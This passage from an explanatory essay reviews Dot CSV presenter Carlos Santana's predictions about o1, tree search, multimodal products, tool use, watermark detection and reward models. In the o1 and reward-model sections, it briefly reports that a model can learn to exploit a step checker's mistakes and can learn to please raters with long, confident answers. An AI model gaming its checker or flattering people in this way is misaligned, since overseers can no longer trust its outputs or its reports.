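or 89%. But if you then pick a chain at random, you are back to 20%. Now add a checker that accepts 90% of right chains and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 chains it will accept 18 right and 8 wrong, so a chain it accepts is right about 69% of the time. Real chains do worse than this sum, because attempts by one model tend to share mistakes.

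OpenAI found the same gap with a version of o1 that it entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports that the system wrote thousands of candidate programs but could submit only 50 per problem. Random choices would have averaged 156 points, while OpenAI's selection method scored 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal line, because the candidates included many good programs that the selection method had missed.

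Santana's most ambitious suggestion is tree search, with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as the model. To open a stuck jar you might twist the lid or reach for a hammer, and each choice leads to further ones. Monte Carlo tree search explores such a tree a little at a time. AlphaGo repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of

average result so far + bonus for a promising move it has rarely tried

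then judged the position it reached and used that judgement to update every move on the way there. If a branch went badly, the search shifted to another. Santana argued that with enough computing power, a language model exploring reasoning in this way might find strategies no human had thought of, as AlphaGo had. He left open whether o1 really did this, and said that much about it was unknown.

Soon after the launch, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* also described the model as searching while the user waits. The comparison with Go is imperfect because a line of reasoning can continue in countless ways, while Go has a limited set of legal moves. Reasoning also lacks a definite winner. Brown added that AlphaGo's search did not even carry over to poker, and valued o1 for having a more general way to think for longer.

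The other difficulty was in the announcement Santana linked under the video, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of problems from a hard American maths exam, while o1 solved 74% with a single sample per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. By far the largest gain therefore came without choosing between attempts. This made a many-chains explanation less likely but did not rule it out, because a single sample could in principle have had a search hidden inside it.

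### What OpenAI has disclosed

The 2025 paper describes o1 as a language model that writes one extended chain of thought and has learned to use it well through reinforcement learning. Within that chain, the model can notice a mistake, break a problem into parts or abandon an approach. It was the special contest version that sampled and sorted thousands of programs. OpenAI then tested o3, o1's successor, without the elaborate selection method. It generated about 1,000 programs per problem, submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, and scored 395.64 points. o3 had also learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster one, a strategy that OpenAI says emerged from training.

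Santana was therefore right about the most important point, that o1 combined a language model with reinforcement learning, which his 2023 history had placed in the field's next stage. He was probably wrong about o1 searching an explicit tree. The model backtracks in its text, writing something like "wait, this is wrong" and trying another way. Hunter Lightman, first author of the step-checking paper and a member of the o1 team, told Sequoia Capital that he had not expected an autoregressive model to do this. *o1 a technical primer* calls it "implicit search", in which the model explores alternatives without a separate program to manage the branches.

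The AlphaGo comparison fits o1's use of thinking time better than it fits the idea of superhuman invention. Brown recalled that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and, without that time, was noticeably worse than top players. Asked whether o1 had produced anything like AlphaGo's famous surprise moves, Lightman remembered a contest problem that o1 solved by a strange method. He thought it had probably missed the normal solution and kept trying until something worked.

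OpenAI has not said exactly what it rewarded during o1's training. It may have checked only final answers, as STaR does, or individual steps as well. Training against a step checker is risky because a model can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes instead of reasoning better, as *VeriGate* (2026) explains. Outsiders cannot work out what OpenAI rewarded by reading o1's raw chain of thought, because OpenAI hides it from users and shows a summary instead, partly for competitive reasons.

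## How does the channel handle launch events, limits and hype, and how have its judgements held up?

Dot CSV's titles are more dramatic than its videos. The title of the o1 video includes the phrase "RAZONAMIENTO SOBREHUMANO" (superhuman reasoning). But in the video, according to Video Highlight's outline, Santana calls the model's reasoning imperfect and says much remained unknown about how evenly it would perform across tasks. He did not expect a sudden change in daily life, because people had needed time to work out what ChatGPT was good for and he thought o1 would need time too. He is also restrained for a launch in his description of the GPT-4o video, where he writes that the model would make the world change "un poquito más" (a little bit more).

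Those are edited analyses, which give a presenter time to calm down. Santana also has a Twitch account, but no record turned up of a livestream about an OpenAI or Google event, so how he reacts on the day is unclear. Little turned up on his coverage of 2025 and 2026 models either. WakameTube, a site that mirrors YouTube listings, shows a 2026 video called "TRICK! ACTIVATE the NEW VOICE MODEL with GPT 5.5" on a channel named Dot CSV Lab. The listing doesn't name the owner, but the channel's name and the video's subject fit Santana's 2023 announcement of a channel for trying out new tools.

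### From the demonstration to the product

Santana wrote in the description of his GPT-4o video that the model would soon be available "en su totalidad" (in full) to every user. In the video, he expected AI's improved ability to listen, speak and see to have a large effect within months. But paying users in the European Union did not get the new voice mode until October 2024, five months after the presentation, and GPT-4o's own image generation did not reach ChatGPT until March 2025. OpenAI then described the image generator as autoregressive, as Santana had guessed.

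Sora's release was slower still. OpenAI presented it in February 2024, opened it to the public that December and did not offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025. Viewers in Spain therefore waited about a year to find out whether ordinary prompts worked as well as the ones OpenAI had picked. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 Introduces GPT-5 Pro API, Agent Kit, and More* (2025), the company added the next version, Sora 2, to its API in October 2025, which let other companies' software use the model directly. By then Sora was a commercial video tool, which is less than the world simulator in Santana's title, although commercial success would not have settled whether it simulates the world.

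Santana's forecast for GPT-5 was only partly right. He wrote that multimodality would be OpenAI's big bet for GPT-4o and future models such as GPT-5. GPT-5 accepted images when it came out in August 2025, but OpenAI built the launch around reasoning, with a program that sent each question to either a fast model or one that reasons before answering. Santana had noticed this change of direction within four months of the GPT-4o video, when he described o1 as the start of a second phase in OpenAI's plans.

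### A web host and a large audience

The GPT-4o video description, as reproduced by Video Highlight, includes a discount code for Hostinger. Hostinger has no obvious interest in a favourable verdict on the model, but both it and Santana benefit from a large audience. That gives Santana a reason to make every launch sound important, whichever company is behind it, and may help to explain the capital letters. Neither the GPT-4o description nor the o1 one mentions payment from OpenAI.

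### Bubbles, winters and routine

In November 2025 Santana was the guest on Sintonía, a podcast from the Andalusian research institute DaSCI, recorded at a regional AI congress. DaSCI's *Episode 51* (2025), subtitled "AI, Beyond the Hype", asks whether AI was approaching the "Productivity Plateau". The phrase comes from the consultancy Gartner's curve for new technologies, in which expectations rise sharply, collapse, then recover to a plateau where people use the technology routinely.

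The description also raises the prospect of an investment bubble and an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in the field decline, as they did in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Either can happen without the other. Investors in Victorian railways, for example, lost fortunes even though the technology worked. No AI winter had arrived by December 2026, but that is weak evidence about whether investors had overpaid.

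All this is the institute's wording, which lists subjects for discussion without giving Santana's answers. The institute also claims that generative AI had made the EU's AI Act obsolete, which may or may not be his view. Either way, the claim is too strong. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT, but legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, which took effect three months before the episode came out.

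When asked in the October 2026 interview how people were handling AI, he told Górriz that humans are poor at predicting the future but good at adapting, and that "rápidamente convertimos la novedad en cotidianidad" (we quickly turn novelty into everyday life). He thought this was why people fail to notice how fast things are moving, though in his view anyone who extrapolates from the pace of recent years can see that the world will change enormously.

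There is some tension here, because extrapolating is a way of predicting. It can be reliable about the direction of change and still be hopeless about dates. An ability that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, while one that doubles every six months grows 64-fold. Forecasters who assume either rate will correctly say that a great deal is about to change, but only the one who has the rate right will have made useful plans.

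Three weeks later he gave a lecture in Murcia, "El futuro de la IA: más allá del hype" (the future of AI: beyond the hype). According to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves*, he urged the audience to distinguish the promises of the moment from the technology's real potential. The advice is good but general, and it is harder to judge because the university's account gives no example of a promise he told them to disbelieve. His earlier expectations are specific enough to check.

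### Talking to the video editor

In 2022 he told Jot Down Kids that people would control software by talking to it, and gave his video editor as an example. By 2026 this was an ordinary feature of large products. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) describes people using "Preguntar a Maps" (Ask Maps) for longer and more complex questions, and announces a similar feature for YouTube. OpenAI had also begun to let other companies' programs run inside ChatGPT, with their buttons and menus appearing in the conversation.

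The usual method is called tool use. The software's developer gives the language model a list of the operations available and what each one needs. The model then turns the user's sentence into a command that the software can carry out. For Santana's two examples the result might be

cut(start = 0, end = 10)

change_volume(track = 3, amount = +3 dB)

The editor makes the change and returns the result to the model. Most of the difficulty is with numbers. "Corta el vídeo diez segundos" (cut the video by ten seconds) doesn't specify whether to remove the first ten seconds or the last ten, and "sube el volumen" (turn up the volume) gives no amount. The model has to guess or prompt the user for details, whereas with a mouse the user can specify both directly. This is one reason talking has supplemented the mouse rather than replaced it.

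AI went further in programming than he had suggested. OpenAI's *Presentamos las mejoras de Codex* (2025) describes a coding assistant that can complete tasks on its own from a terminal, a website or a phone. OpenAI said the assistant had worked alone for more than seven hours in tests. Users of such tools state a goal and leave the individual commands to the model.

Video developed in a way that his example did not anticipate. Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026) introduces Gemini Omni, which takes any mixture of text, images, audio and video and produces new video. This works well for changing the weather in a shot but less well for trimming an interview, because the model may redraw frames that an editing program would leave unchanged. As of 2024, Santana still did his own editing, according to the credits of the GPT-4o video.

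### Text that nobody can spot

Santana also expected in 2022 that people would be unable to tell machine text from human writing. Jones and Bergen (2025) tested this in conversation in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a young, rather introverted internet user, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% when it had only basic instructions. Santana was right about short conversations, provided the model was told to play a persona.

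A reader's failure to spot a machine doesn't mean that a program will fail too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a hidden signal. Before the model chooses each token, the program uses the previous one to split the vocabulary into two random halves, and slightly favours tokens from one half. Readers notice nothing. A detector that can reproduce the split counts how many of the n tokens come from the favoured halves, calls that number g, and computes

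z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Ordinary text should have about half its tokens there by chance. If 130 of 200 tokens are there, z is about 4.2, a score that roughly one in 90,000 ordinary texts would reach by luck. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out. DaSCI asked on its podcast whether open models would make detection a lost battle. Detection probably won't work on text from people determined to hide its origin.

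### Reasoning beyond people

Santana's forecast in the o1 video was bolder. He expected that language models might come to outdo people at reasoning, as AlphaGo had at Go, and that such systems would change engineering and research. He also relayed Noam Brown's aim of building models that think for hours or days, and asked when the answer would justify the cost. He gave no dates, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong, but events moved quickly enough to test it.

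A year later, in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). OpenAI said that GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote candidate solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Santana had proposed that o1 worked in a similar way, by making many attempts and selecting among them. He was probably wrong about o1, but the later contest system did use this method.

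Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Roughly a tenth of the human contestants also won gold, so the systems performed at the level of very gifted teenagers. The organisers already had solutions to the problems.

Research is a better test of Santana's comparison with AlphaGo, which rested on the discovery of strategies no human had found. In 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a central conjecture in geometry, and that autumn AI systems settled far more famous mathematical problems. In mathematics, at least, his expectation has come true, and sooner than the video's cautious tone suggested.

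### Problems without an answer sheet

Reinforcement learning works well on contest programs and mathematical proofs because a computer can check them, so the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DaSCI's podcast named problems without this kind of check, such as software architecture and creative writing, as the next big challenge. The wording is again the institute's, but the idea follows from Santana's o1 video, where he stressed that a model exploring many lines of reasoning needs something like a teacher to judge them.

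Developers do have a substitute in human rankings, like the ones that helped to shape ChatGPT. They train a second model to give each answer a score r that fits people's choices between pairs of answers, A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The score then serves as the language model's reward, so the model learns to please the people who made the comparisons, or a model's imitation of them. If they prefer long answers and confident phrasing, the language model will learn to produce both.

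The podcast's two examples, software architecture and short stories, are hard for different reasons. Good architecture makes a program easy to change years later, so developers find out late whether a design was good. There may never be a settled verdict on a short story, since sensible readers can disagree about it for ever. Progress should therefore come sooner on architecture, where developers can shorten the wait by simulating later changes and seeing what breaks.

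A similar approach can work for other matters of judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, which researchers often call taste. Suppose a model and an expert each choose experiments on the same problem, and the same program runs both sets so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. If the expert's choices take 200 hours of computing to reach a given result and the model's take 100, the model has shown better taste, at least on that problem.

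Part of the hurdle is therefore lower than the podcast's description suggests. People can check some judgements if they are willing to run an experiment, although no such experiment will settle which of two short stories is better.
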